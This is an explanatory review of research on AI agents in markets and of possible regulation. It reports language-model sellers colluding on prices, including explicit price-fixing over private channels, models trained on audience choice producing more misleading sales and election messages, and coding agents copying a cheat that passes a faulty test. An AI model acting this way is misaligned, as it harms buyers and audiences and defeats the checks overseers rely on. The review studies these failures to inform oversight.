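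Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that experiments with near-identical sellers exaggerate the danger of collusion. Two patient agents in their market held prices 22% above the competitive level. Prices were only 10% above it when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and 7% when one had less data about its rival. The increase was between 2% and 8% when an agent competed against an older kind of learning program, and 3% with five language-model sellers.

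These results are a good reason not to extend the two-seller findings to every market, but they are less reassuring about small markets. Three sellers reached 36%, more than two did. Only some kinds of variety among sellers protect buyers. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one still gave 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two firms gave their agents different instructions.

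The agents in these experiments could not talk to each other. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a market in which three to eight sellers shared a private channel. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When every direct channel was removed, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic does not report the price levels or the number of runs, so readers cannot tell how much buyers lost or whether prices were as high without direct communication.

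When agents coordinate prices through messages, the messages are evidence of it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival vending businesses and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Anyone who read that agent's messages could have identified the problem. Without messages, an inspector sees only that sellers charge the same price, which can also result from strong competition.

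Copies of one model also tend to act alike at the same time, even without a market. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. In another, agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity checked it up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. This matters for any limit on a total, because an allowance based on average use, like the one in the 3.5 GHz band, would be dangerous if thousands of copies of one agent reacted to the same signal.

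### Models trained to win an audience

Sellers also compete through what they tell people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who chose between them. The model then trained on the winning message. In a second version, which El and Zou call text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

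GPT-4o checked the messages for harm, such as product claims that the description didn't support. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
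| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate.

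The effect looks larger in the paper's abstract, which pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those two numbers come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. That is still about 3,200 more misleading pitches per million. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

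The proxy here is the share of messages that a checker flags. It leaves out how many people read a message, whether they believed it and how much it harmed them. It also leaves out the customers that honest rivals lose to false claims. A post that gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78 counted as disinformation, just as a post about an invented attack would have.

Unlike a high price, a false claim is visible in one agent's conduct, because an inspector can compare the pitch with the product. The harm can also arise without a second optimizer. The same model wrote both messages in each training pair, so the pressure came from the audience's choices rather than from an adapting rival. Competition would add pressure if honest sellers lost business, but El and Zou did not test that.

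### Agents that copy a cheat

A limit on false claims or high prices would need an automatic check, and agents can learn from one another how to pass a check without doing what it is meant to ensure. Vaid studied this with programming problems in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Each problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that produced the answer the test required.

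When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer caught and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. The record contained working code for a test that no honest code could pass.

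In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Cheating spread in a similar way among operators of 5 GHz radios, who told each other which country setting would switch off radar detection.

Several details limit the result. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Cheating arose by itself in 33% of team agents, but much of it came from telling agents, in one sentence of the instructions, that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted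 cheat.

Vaid counted instances of cheating but did not measure how bad code would harm the people who rely on it. The most important finding for third parties is that the same model, with the same instructions, behaved well alone but badly alongside other agents, so it would have passed a test run in isolation.

### Whether existing law is enough

Many economists and lawyers doubt that pricing agents need new rules. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* sets out their case before arguing against it. Courts have long inferred coordination from market structure, patterns in prices and expert testimony, and they could give more weight to outcomes and less to intent. Managers may lawfully watch a rival's price and follow it, so a stricter rule for software would need justification. Simulated markets also leave out changing costs, new competitors and much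 else that makes coordination hard.

The paper replies that the law tolerates silent coordination among people only because they struggle to sustain it, whereas agents can do so easily. The experiments support this claim about agents when there are two or three similar sellers. When there are five sellers, or when the sellers are very different from one another, Keppo and colleagues' results support the critics.

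Existing law looks adequate where one agent's conduct is enough to show the wrong. An offer to fix prices is evidence of an agreement whether a person or a program sends it. El and Zou note that the invented silicone could breach Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. A firm also can't easily blame its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as telling companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

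Silent price matching is hard to challenge under US competition law, which mostly requires proof of an agreement, because there may be no agreement. California recently made it easier to bring a claim without direct evidence of a conspiracy, but a court must still decide whether high prices came from coordination or from an innocent cause such as higher costs. Competition law and Section 5 regulate conduct, without setting a numerical limit on how much buyers as a whole may lose.

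### Who would measure and who would pay

*Collusion Risks* proposes that reasoning agents pass a behavioral test before they make market decisions. The burden would be on firms to show that their agents compete. The test markets would have to stay secret and change often, so that developers could not train agents to pass them. A similar problem arose with weather radar, when some 5 GHz devices detected every certification signal but missed the real radar.

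Even with secrecy, a certificate for the model alone would mean little, because Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model competes or keeps prices high depending on the market data it receives. The test would have to include the data feed and a realistic set of rivals, and a firm's actual rivals can change soon after it passes.

Charging sellers for the harm would be closer to the price on exposure in the radio models. El and Zou want incentives that make companies bear the social costs of their agents, but they don't specify a charge. *Collusion Risks* tested a crude version in which another copy of the language model fined the sellers. Δ fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a change well within the uncertainty, and the fines took a few percent of profits.

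A better-designed charge would still require measuring how far prices are above the competitive level. This is possible in the laboratory, where everyone can calculate the competitive price because the experimenters wrote the formula for demand, but nobody knows that formula in a real market. A flat tax on every transaction would not need this measurement, but it would fall equally on sales at fair and inflated prices, and sellers could pass it on to the buyers it was meant to protect.

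Other proposals rely on watching the whole market. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) looks for AI counterparts to the measures that people use against cartels. According to that paper, a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Hammond and colleagues named collusion, conflict and failed coordination as the three basic ways that multi-agent systems fail. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) ask who can act on each risk. They distinguish agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

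Online marketplaces belong to the middle group. The study summary in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) describes participants sharing their monitoring data so that the operator of the common framework can look for synchronized price changes and trigger a "circuit breaker". This measures the whole market, where the harm is visible. But prices also move together when a shared cost rises, so the operator would need cost data to tell these changes from harmful ones. The operator also may not be neutral, because a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale can earn more when prices are high.

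The department's summary also describes agent identities tied to a principal, which would let a marketplace recognise when several agents belong to one owner. Limits could then apply to each owner instead of each agent. The identities would give a buyer or a court someone to hold liable. Most of the registers this requires don't exist yet on the open internet.

The study by Reid and colleagues maps gaps but makes no policy recommendations, and the department's summary doesn't specify the level at which a circuit breaker should trip. *Collusion Risks* leaves the design of a full certification to others. Until someone sets such thresholds, there is no agreed limit on how much a market of individually compliant agents may cost buyers.
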